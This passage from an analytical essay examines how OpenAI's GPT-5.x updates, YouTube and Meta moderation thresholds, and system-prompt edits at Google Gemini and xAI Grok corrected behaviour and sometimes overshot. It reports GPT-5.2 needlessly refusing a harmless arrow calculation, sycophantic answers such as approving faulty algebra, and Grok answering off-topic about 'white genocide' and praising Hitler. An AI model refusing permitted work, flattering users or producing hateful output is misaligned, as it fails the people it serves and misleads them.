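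That second habit may have come from an earlier and more targeted correction. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress and respond in language that feels "supportive and grounding". A phrase that helps someone in a crisis irritates someone asking about a spreadsheet, and the model may have learned to use such language without learning when it was appropriate. This is only a guess, because OpenAI didn't name a cause and GPT-5.2 was a newer model with other changes.

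OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant twice before replacing it. On January 22, 2026, it edited the system prompt to make the default personality more conversational. Nineteen days later it released an update with a more "measured and grounded" tone. Without ratings of both versions, there is no good reason to count the January edit as an overshoot that the February update corrected, even though the two changes seem to go in opposite directions. A conversational reply can also be measured, and OpenAI did not cite complaints about the January edit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the February update "Not a huge change".

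### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, in an explicit attempt to correct overcaution. It illustrated the change with a request for help calculating an arrow's flight over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first said it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then offered fictional numbers instead. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the wind, then worked through an example.

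Another of OpenAI's examples shows a shallower correction, which removed an annoying phrase but kept the reassurance. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the old model began by assuring them that they were not broken. OpenAI presented the new answer as free of this unnecessary reassurance, but its first sentence includes "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them", and a later heading reads "You might not be the problem". The new answer is also longer in structure, with nine numbered points instead of six.

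The safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) are more informative. They come from two sets of tests. One uses difficult conversations based on real use, which OpenAI built around cases where its existing models fell short. The other measures how many of the model's replies break the rules during a long conversation with a simulated user. The table converts OpenAI's scores into percentage failure rates. Because the tests are deliberately hard, ordinary conversations would produce far fewer failures.

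| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 3.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Nonviolent crime | 34.4 | 16.8 | 7.9 |
| Self-harm | 12.6 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Biology | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sexual content | 7.0 | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Hate | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.1 | 14.8 | 21.9 |
| Mental health, long conversations | 16.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
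| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 15.5 | 8.0 | 8.9 |

GPT-5.2 is the strongest candidate for an overshoot in the sequence. The first two columns show that it failed much less often than GPT-5.1 on nonviolent crime, self-harm and mental health, and OpenAI later agreed that it refused too much. But it also failed more often on hate, at 14.9 percent against 4.1, which doesn't fit a model that had simply become stricter about everything. OpenAI gave no rate of needless refusals for either model, so it isn't certain that GPT-5.2 refused more harmless requests than GPT-5.1 did.

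With GPT-5.3, failures on sexual content nearly doubled and failures on self-harm rose in both sets of tests. OpenAI treated these as real regressions but said the increases for graphic violence and violent crime had low statistical significance, even though the one for graphic violence, from 14.8 to 21.9 percent, was the largest in the table. Sample size probably explains this. By the usual formula for two independent percentages, the graphic violence increase would be significant at the 5 percent level with about 230 conversations per model, so OpenAI may have had fewer. The smaller rise in self-harm failures, from 7.7 to 10.5 percent, would need about 800.

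OpenAI also stated that GPT-5.3 performed better on average than GPT-5.1 and worse than GPT-5.2. This is true of a simple average over all eleven rows, which gives failure rates of 10.1 percent for GPT-5.1, 7.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 7.9 percent for GPT-5.3. On the first eight rows alone, GPT-5.3 has the highest rate, at 9.5 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for GPT-5.1 and 8.4 percent for GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have weighted the categories differently.

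In live trials before the launch, OpenAI did not see an increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why these results differed from those of the other tests. The difficult conversations in the other tests may have exaggerated a weakness that rarely matters in practice. Or conversations about self-harm may have been too rare in the live trials for a modest increase to show up. OpenAI relied on safeguards outside the model to catch some of the sexual content the model let through.

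These results show part of the expected trade-off, since a correction aimed at needless refusals came with more harmful compliance in at least two categories. But failures on nonviolent crime fell by more than half. If GPT-5.3 also refused fewer harmless requests on that subject, it must have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. OpenAI claimed a significant reduction in unnecessary refusals but gave no number, so outsiders cannot tell how much helpfulness the model gained for each additional unsafe answer.

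OpenAI knew the safety scores when it released the model, which suggests a deliberate tradeoff, but it had not written down a limit beforehand, so the outcome could equally have been an overshoot that it decided to tolerate. Some of the worst increases were in subjects that probably drew the loudest complaints about preachiness, but OpenAI never broke those complaints down by topic.

The same document includes HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. GPT-5.3's overall score fell from 55.4 to 54.1 percent, and its score on the hard questions from 26.8 to 25.9, with answers of almost the same length. On criteria that physicians might care about more than the total, the changes were larger:

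| Behavior on HealthBench | Change from GPT-5.2, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asking for missing information | +4.4 |
| Hedging when the uncertainty cannot be resolved | +4.0 |
| Accuracy when the local health system matters but is unclear | −5.5 |
| Handling possible emergencies, especially asking for context before a referral | −10.1 |

The improved hedging is a good sign for the correction, because OpenAI set out to remove needless caveats and the model became better at including necessary ones. The drop in performance on emergencies is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model became less cautious than it should be. The model could have sent people to a hospital without asking enough questions, which would be excess caution, or asked questions when it should have sent them there immediately. OpenAI did not specify which.

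### From GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2

On March 16, OpenAI revised GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and offers that begin "If you want…". Such offers predate the correction that removed the lectures. In the example answers that OpenAI published at launch, GPT-5.2 also ends with them. One proposes to examine whether a baseball signing improves competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". People may have noticed the offers more once the lectures were gone.

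The next default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, arrived on May 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised tighter answers with less formatting, fewer follow-up questions and fewer gratuitous emojis, while keeping the warmth. Twenty-three days later, OpenAI issued a revision with fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that an OpenAI research lead called the previous version "too bullet pilled". The May 5 correction had fallen short rather than overshot, and the original complaint remained.

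Changes to length and formatting have moved in one direction. OpenAI described GPT-4o as slightly more concise in March 2025, then promised tighter or less formatted answers on May 5, May 28 and August 6, 2026. None of these changes led to a release that made answers longer again, as at least one should have if broad corrections regularly went too far. Perhaps each correction was too small, or new training kept making answers long again. Raters often prefer answers that look thorough, which would push the model toward longer answers even as OpenAI tried to shorten them.

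An example in OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) suggests what the opposite failure could look like. It compares two answers to someone who wants to cycle to the beach without getting soaked. The older model's answer is more than twice as long and mentions an official warning about surf and rip currents. The newer model's answer covers rain and wind but omits the warning. OpenAI considered this an improvement, and it is one for a cyclist who stays on the road, but the omission could matter to a cyclist who decides to swim.

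ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users changed less steadily. The research lead said that the May 28 revision also reduced sycophancy, but gave no figures. On June 24, OpenAI revised the model again and called it "more fun to talk to" (quoted in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the model would now adapt when users "push back on an answer" instead of repeating its original approach. Six weeks later, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol offers a correction when merely agreeing wouldn't help.

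These changes could be a swing back and forth, with less sycophancy in May, more deference in June, and more correction in August. The three aims can also coexist, because a good model gives way to sound objections and resists empty ones. Deciding between these readings requires the two sycophancy rates described in the previous section, and OpenAI released neither.

One of OpenAI's own examples suggests that GPT-5.5 Instant still had room for improvement. A user shows the model some faulty algebra and asks, "look okay?" The model replies that it is correct, then checks the result, finds that it is wrong and solves the problem properly. OpenAI presented this answer as better than that of GPT-5.3 Instant, which also approved the work before checking it but never found the right solution.

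GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 as the default in October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reports protests over OpenAI's plan to withdraw GPT-5.6 on December 23. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the old model call its replacement inferior. So far, the only evidence about this change is complaints, and a complaint that a model is worse does not show which quality got worse or whether a correction pushed that quality too far.

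### Other explanations for the complaints

Different people may have complained each time. OpenAI said in August 2026 that 1 billion people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them disliked a new default enough to write about it, 100,000 people would complain, more than enough to fill a forum and several news articles. Even the best tone could therefore draw angry complaints from users who want more warmth, and a slightly cooler one could draw them from a different group. Neither group's complaints would show that a change had overshot the best tone.

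Surveying the same users before and after a change would distinguish an overshoot from complaints by separate groups. If the change overshot, many users who disliked the old version should dislike the new one for the opposite reason. If the complaints came from separate groups, most users who disliked the old version should be satisfied with the new one. OpenAI's side-by-side comparisons might contain some of this information, but public complaints do not.

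The models also changed in many ways at once. GPT-5.3 Instant had a new tone, used web searches differently, and made fewer factual errors. On prompts about subjects such as medicine and law, OpenAI measured 26.8 percent fewer hallucinations (invented facts) when the model could search the web and 19.7 percent fewer when it couldn't. OpenAI then reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 on a similar set of prompts. Someone who found the newer model less preachy may partly have been responding to better answers. A model that is right more often can also justifiably disagree more often, so more frequent objections from a later model wouldn't by themselves show reflexive disagreement.

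In early 2026, a ChatGPT user could easily have blamed the wrong change for hastier answers. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower version of the model, spent on a question at two of its settings, because people preferred faster responses. It accidentally reduced the time at a third setting, Extended, as well, and did not restore it until February 4. A person who noticed hastier answers on Extended during that period would have been right, but the new personality was not the cause, because that prompt edit applied to GPT-5.2 Instant.

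Commercial choices also account for some of the pattern. The January reduction traded depth for speed, which customers notice and which costs less to provide. The June revision of GPT-5.5 Instant improved advice about shopping and local businesses. Neither change was a response to flattery or preaching, even if it altered how the model came across. OpenAI also routinely withdraws old models, generally 90 days after their successors appear, and running fewer models frees computing capacity. Users who were happy with the old version then have to switch, and they tend to protest when it is retired. Axios warned in May 2026 that even subtle changes to a chatbot can trigger a backlash. That risk applies to any change, including one in the right direction by the right amount.

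## Swings in platform moderation

Social media companies were balancing the same two errors in content moderation years before chatbots became popular, and they publish more figures about these errors than OpenAI does. Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, hide or leave alone. People can't read every post, so a *classifier* (a program trained to recognize one type of content) scores each one for how likely it is to break a rule. The system can remove posts above a certain score without human review. Employees choose that threshold, whereas researchers have to infer a chatbot's threshold from its refusals.

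### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's classifiers normally flag videos for human reviewers, who clear millions of harmless ones every quarter. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in spring 2020, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let the classifiers remove videos on their own. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing that it would also remove harmless videos. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy.

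According to Tubefilter, YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of the year and 11.4 million in the second. Removals for suspected extremism or danger to children more than tripled. People appealed fewer than 3 percent of the second-quarter removals, but the number of appeals doubled from the previous quarter, and the share that succeeded rose from 25 to 50 percent. YouTube therefore restored about four times as many videos as in the first quarter, although removals had not quite doubled.

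People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so it doesn't follow that half of all the removals were mistakes. The restored videos made up at most 1.5 percent of removals, but the share of mistakes was probably higher, since many people never appeal. Uploaders also had less reason to appeal that quarter, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for most removals that no human had reviewed. The company gave no estimate of how many harmful videos stayed up, so outsiders can't tell how much protection came with the extra mistakes.

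YouTube chose this trade knowingly, since it foresaw the mistakes and put more resources into handling appeals. Its product chief, Neal Mohan, later said that the company was bringing more reviewers back. This may not have been a reversal, because YouTube was already reassigning reviewers as they became able to return. Reviewers can also recognize that one video of a dare is harmless and a similar one is dangerous, which a higher threshold can't do.

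### Meta's thresholds after October 7, 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, comments on Instagram in the region increased to five to ten times their previous number. Instagram's owner, Meta, had been suppressing comments that a classifier rated at least 80 percent likely to be hostile. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta lowered that threshold to 40 percent. The change worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25 percent. Some employees objected because Meta had promised to apply its rules equally around the world. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a summary by one of the Wall Street Journal reporters who broke the story, quotes an employee who wrote that Meta's words and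 actions "seem completely opposed".

If the scores were accurate probabilities, an 80 percent threshold would make sense for a company that considered hiding a harmless comment four times as bad as missing a hostile one. A 25 percent threshold would make sense if the company considered it only a third as bad. Meta said that more of the Palestinian comments broke its rules and that it wanted similar results everywhere. But with accurate scores, a region that produces more hostile comments will have more of them above the same threshold, so a higher rate of hostile comments is not by itself a reason to lower the threshold.

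A better defense would be that the classifier scored hostile comments in Palestinian Arabic too low, so a lower threshold might have made enforcement more equal. The classifier probably had trouble with the dialect. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) quotes an earlier audit, commissioned by Meta, which found that the company's Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. But lowering the threshold on such a classifier also hides many harmless comments.

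The Intercept reviewed several hidden comments that seemed harmless, including one with just three Palestinian flags and another with only hashtags such as #Gaza. Meta replied that it hid the flag in certain "offensive" contexts. Instagram wasn't using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on comments, because it lacked the data to make the classifier work. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, said it had received hundreds of examples of incitement in Hebrew that were still online. Instagram was apparently making opposite errors in two languages, which an average for the region could easily have concealed.

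The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, examined the company's response in two expedited decisions that December. It reported that Meta had also lowered the thresholds for automatically removing posts from Israel and Gaza under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. The Board said this made Meta less likely to miss violating posts and more likely to remove posts wrongly, but it gave no count of either error. Meta described the measures as temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by December 11.

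The two posts are weaker evidence about thresholds than they appear. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's system removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. After the Board picked the case, Meta said it couldn't be sure the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited, and restored it behind a warning screen. The Board suggested that the lowered threshold may have contributed to the problem. But the classifiers had rejected the appeal with "a high confidence level", so the system might well have removed the video under the old threshold too.

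The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) describes a change in what Meta meant to remove, and the threshold seems to have played no part. The post was a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and Meta had added it to a bank of banned videos so that its systems would remove every copy. The Board agreed that the removal followed the rule in force at the time. But families had begun sharing such videos to draw attention to the hostages, and Meta decided to allow them. It made the exception around October 20 for accounts on a special review list and on November 16 for everyone else, and told the public on December 5. The Board's main complaint was that Meta had been slow to make the change.

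Other organizations collected far more cases, but these could not be used to calculate a rate. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 instances of online censorship from more than 60 countries and acknowledged that they were not necessarily representative. The lower thresholds very likely caused some wrongful removals, but it is unknown how many they caused or how many hostile posts they stopped.

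### Meta's turn toward less enforcement

In January 2025 Meta moved the other way, with changes that reached far beyond one region. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote, "We have been over-enforcing our rules", as quoted in WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. Meta kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, but relied more on users to report milder ones. It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and raised its thresholds for removing content.

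Meta then published figures for both errors. It eventually settled on precision, the share of removals that were correct, as its measure for wrongful removals. The nearest figure for missed violations is prevalence, the share of content views that show violating content. The table tracks violent and graphic content on Facebook from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) through its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and the explanations are Meta's own.

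| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent content on Facebook, percent of views | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals in December, excluding large spam attacks | 0.06–0.07 | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09 | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
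| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20 | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16 | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21 | Real-world events |

Other categories changed less, with some rising and others falling. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent by mid-2026, after Meta started using large language models to find more of it. Some changes began before the new policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) records less nudity on both platforms and more violent content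 on Instagram, and links both changes to adjustments in detection.

The bug shows that an error rate can jump without a deliberate correction. Someone who saw only a chart of false positives might have mistaken the rise in late 2025 for a return to stricter enforcement.

### Did Meta's systems become more accurate?

Meta could have halved its mistakes by removing less content, without becoming more accurate. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that more enforcement produces more mistakes even when precision is stable. Suppose a company removes 1 million posts a day and 15 percent of the removals are mistakes. If it removes half as many with the same precision, mistakes fall from 150,000 to 75,000 a day, but another 425,000 posts that break the rules stay up each day unless someone reports them.

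Meta's removals did fall by about half. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025, down from 730 million the quarter before, and fewer hateful posts than in any quarter since 2018. Meta didn't explain how it had calculated the 50 percent reduction in mistakes. It claimed that reduction for the United States, but the removal figures aren't limited to that country, so the two aren't exactly comparable.

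The later claim of a 75 percent reduction is harder to explain this way, unless American removals also fell by about three quarters. Some improvement in accuracy is plausible, because switching off the least accurate systems should raise the average. Precision does seem to have risen, from 80–90 percent in December 2024 to a little over 90 percent, though the earlier estimate excluded large spam attacks and may not be comparable. Raising the threshold would also have increased precision, even if the system got no better at telling violations from acceptable posts, because the remaining removals would be the posts it scored as most likely to break the rules.

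A company's overall precision mostly reflects its precision on the type of content it removes most often. Meta says it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92 percent precision and 10 million posts for violence with 60 percent precision (both rates are invented), its overall precision would be 91 percent. That would look fine even though two in five removals for violence were wrong. Meta estimates precision by type of violation when it counts mistakes, so it could publish those figures.

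The choice of denominator also greatly affects how large the error looks. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the same quarter, or over half a million a day across the two platforms.

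None of these figures measures missed violations. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, the company estimates precision from samples of content it has already acted on, so a violating post it never noticed can't affect the result.

Prevalence reflects misses, but it also depends on what people post and how reviewers label the samples. Meta changed its reviewers' training and procedures in 2025, and said this largely accounted for the third quarter's increases in nudity, violent content and bullying. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta gave the same reason for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram and said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The published prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026, but some of that increase surely comes from changes in measurement. Meta could find out how much by having reviewers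 relabel the old samples under the new procedures.

The best evidence of a real trade-off comes from a quarter in which Meta didn't attribute an increase to the labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that violent content increased on Facebook "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". The company had little reason to say this if it wasn't true. It then took steps to limit the increase, including better guidance on enforcement, which suggests that violent content had risen more than it wanted. This is the closest Meta's figures come to confirming an overshoot, although the company never said how large an increase it had been prepared to accept.

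### Two outside studies

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation, published a much more alarming account in June 2026. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most followers. They used language models to find comments from the six months before and after the change that broke Meta's current rules. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

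Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 to 5.6 million, which most of the headlines left out. Threats and hate speech therefore rose considerably less as a share of all comments than they did in number.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Before, per 100,000 comments | After, per 100,000 comments |
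|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

The rates of threats and hateful comments rose to about 1.7 times their earlier levels, and the rate of bullying didn't change. The number of threats rose fourfold, which matters most to a politician's staff, since someone has to read them and decide which to take to the police. But the rate is more relevant to whether weaker filtering let more abuse through.

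Even the increase in the rate may have other causes. Meta had started recommending political posts more widely, which probably brought in more readers who disliked the politician. The second period also covers the start of Donald Trump's new term. Meta reduced automatic enforcement in all three areas, so if weaker filtering were the main cause, bullying should have become more common too. When people checked the models' classifications, about 79 percent were correct. The errors could distort the counts but would affect the ratios less if they were similar in both periods.

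Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. That could be true across all of Facebook while politicians' pages got worse. Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer did. The researchers avoided this problem by applying the current rules to both periods.

User reports didn't make up for the missing automation. Between the two six-month periods, automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. The campaigners had estimated that the changes could add 277 million harmful posts a year, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. The observed drop in automatic removals comes to about 36 million a year, about an eighth of that estimate, though the two figures may cover different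 policies.

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) relied on trained native speakers rather than a company's own labels. These annotators labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than harmless ones, though it was much better at removing scams.

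The researchers then tested whether classifiers could do better and found no threshold that caught a large share of hateful tweets without wrongly flagging many others. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On average, the 3.2 percent of tweets that the best conventional classifiers scored highest contained about half of the hateful ones. Since only 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful, roughly 95 percent of removals would be mistakes if a platform automatically removed everything in that group. Many of the tweets removed by mistake would be crude or aggressive but not attacks on a protected group.

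The same scores can still help human reviewers decide which tweets to check first. In a simulation, Tonneau and colleagues had reviewers start with the highest-scoring tweets that were also attracting attention. With the number of reviewers Twitter reported having, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80 percent of it in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue. Reviewers would still make mistakes, since even the trained labelers agreed only moderately about what was hateful, but hiring more reviewers can reduce both kinds of error.

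Better classifiers may reduce the need for reviewers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new systems found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. This is Meta's own result for one kind of violation, and hate speech may be harder to classify because it depends more on context.

Tonneau and colleagues also cite leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed only about 5 percent of hateful content in 2021. Kaplan's complaint about over-enforcement therefore needs some qualification. If Facebook's record was similar in 2024, it left most hateful content online and was also wrong about one or two of every ten posts it removed.

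### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Chatbots and platforms both look for rare harms in an enormous amount of ordinary activity, and neither can reliably tell the two apart. A developer that only makes its chatbot less suspicious will therefore probably get the result Meta got in the second quarter of 2025, with fewer needless interventions and more harm. The size of the change at Meta, measured in fractions of a percent of Facebook views, is little help in predicting how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

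Platforms can undo their mistakes more easily than chatbot developers can. Meta still had the Al-Shifa video and could restore it, though a video of a war may lose much of its news value in the meantime. Meta can also remove a post that it wrongly left up, but a chatbot developer can't take back instructions that someone has already read. However, a user who is needlessly refused often needs only a minute to rephrase the question, while someone whose post is removed may wait weeks for an answer to an appeal. A threshold that is right for removing posts could therefore be wrong for refusing requests, even if the harm is the same.

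Appeals let platforms correct wrong decisions and also help them detect when errors are increasing. The decisions that YouTube users appealed were a biased sample, but the jump in successful appeals was an early sign that YouTube's classifiers were making more mistakes. Chatbots have no comparable appeals process. A user who gets a preachy answer can click a thumbs-down button, but nobody then decides whether the answer was wrong.

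A moderation threshold is also simpler to change than a chatbot's behavior. When Meta lowers the score needed to hide a comment, the comments themselves stay the same. Retraining a chatbot to refuse less can change its tone, accuracy and willingness to disagree, so platform data can't be used to estimate the likely size of these side effects.

Finally, platforms often change their rules for political reasons, which changes what counts as a moderation error. Meta's changes of January 2025 came as Trump returned to office, and the company combined higher thresholds with new hate speech rules that allowed some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a left-wing movement, when signs of a threat accompanied the content. People can reasonably call any of these decisions bad, but a post that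 Meta now permits on purpose is not a miss by the company's own standards. Counting it as one would make corrections appear to overshoot more often than they do.

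## Correcting behavior through the system prompt

A developer who edits a system prompt can find out only by testing how much the edit changes the model's behavior, because the effect depends on how the model interprets the new wording. Meta, by contrast, could have counted the extra comments that a lower classifier threshold would hide before lowering it. Developers use prompts anyway because editing one is fast and takes few resources, as OpenAI's overnight edit in April 2025 showed.

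### Why a single line can go too far

Suppose a chatbot agrees with people too much, and its developer adds "Be less agreeable" to the system prompt used in every conversation. The instruction doesn't specify how much less agreeable the model should be. "Less" means less than before, but the prompt doesn't include the model's earlier answers or the complaints about them. The instruction could therefore mean anything from a slight change of manner to constant argument.

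The model also processes the line in conversations where it was never too agreeable. An extreme example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, someone at xAI added an instruction about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when a user asked whether a claim about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok answered about South Africa without mentioning baseball.

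Other lines in the system prompt can amplify the effect of a new one. Requests for more disagreement and for brevity are each reasonable, but together they may lead the model to flatly contradict users without explaining why. A developer who tests the new line by itself will miss this interaction.

Models also respond to the same line to different degrees. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that stressed refusing moved every model the same way, so the direction of a change can be quite predictable. The size is less so, and a line tuned for one model may be too strong for its successor. Outsiders seldom learn how strong a line was, because developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts, according to Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*

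A developer can write a limit or an exception into the line, but has to think of the exception first.

### Google's image generator in 2024

In February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. Image generators had tended to draw people as white, and doctors as men, unless the user asked for something else, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users soon found that Gemini also did this in historical images, producing, for instance, Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google switched off images of people about three weeks after the launch.

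Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want variety, he explained, but someone who asks for people in a particular historical setting should get an accurate picture. He also wrote that over time the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests entirely.

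Raghavan, writing for Google, said the model had overcompensated when it produced the false images. The refusals were a separate problem of too much caution. Google had also tuned Gemini to avoid violent and sexual images and pictures of real people, and that seems a likelier cause of the refusals than the effort to show more kinds of people, though Raghavan didn't link the tuning to the refusals.

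"Tuning" could mean training, a standing instruction or a program that rewrites users' requests, so this may not strictly have been a system prompt failure. But a standing instruction to vary people's ethnicity, which improves pictures of "a doctor", would produce the same error in pictures of "a German soldier in 1943".

### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network. In June 2025, an X user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

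The fix appeared in Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend. It included an instruction to assume that opinions from the media were biased, and another not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. By the morning of July 8, users were complaining about a tilt to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

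In much worse posts the same day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and claimed that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. xAI stopped Grok's public replies that evening and later apologized.

xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blames an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which accidentally brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one element, such as a single prompt line, to measure its effect. It identified three lines, none of them among those added over the holiday weekend:

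- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response".
- The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the second, about reflecting tone, can be harmless. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's exchanges on X, includes one in which a user asks why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water and then swears at Grok. Grok's answer is just as foul-mouthed, but it correctly explains what heat does to muscle. In a hateful thread, though, reflecting the tone adds to the hatred. The first line weakens a reason to hold back, and the third favors whatever gets a reaction. Each reply then becomes part of the thread that the next reply reflects. xAI reported that the lines had reinforced leanings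 that users had already triggered in the same thread. This may be why Grok, as CBS News reported, sometimes admitted an error and then repeated it in the same conversation.

Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits xAI's account. This means the incident combined offensiveness with a kind of sycophancy toward the people provoking Grok.

#### Doubts about xAI's explanation

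Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought the cause was more likely a change in training than a line in the prompt. He told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a company relying on one line to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". But he spoke before xAI published its findings. He was doubting the line about politically incorrect claims and had not seen the three lines that xAI later blamed.

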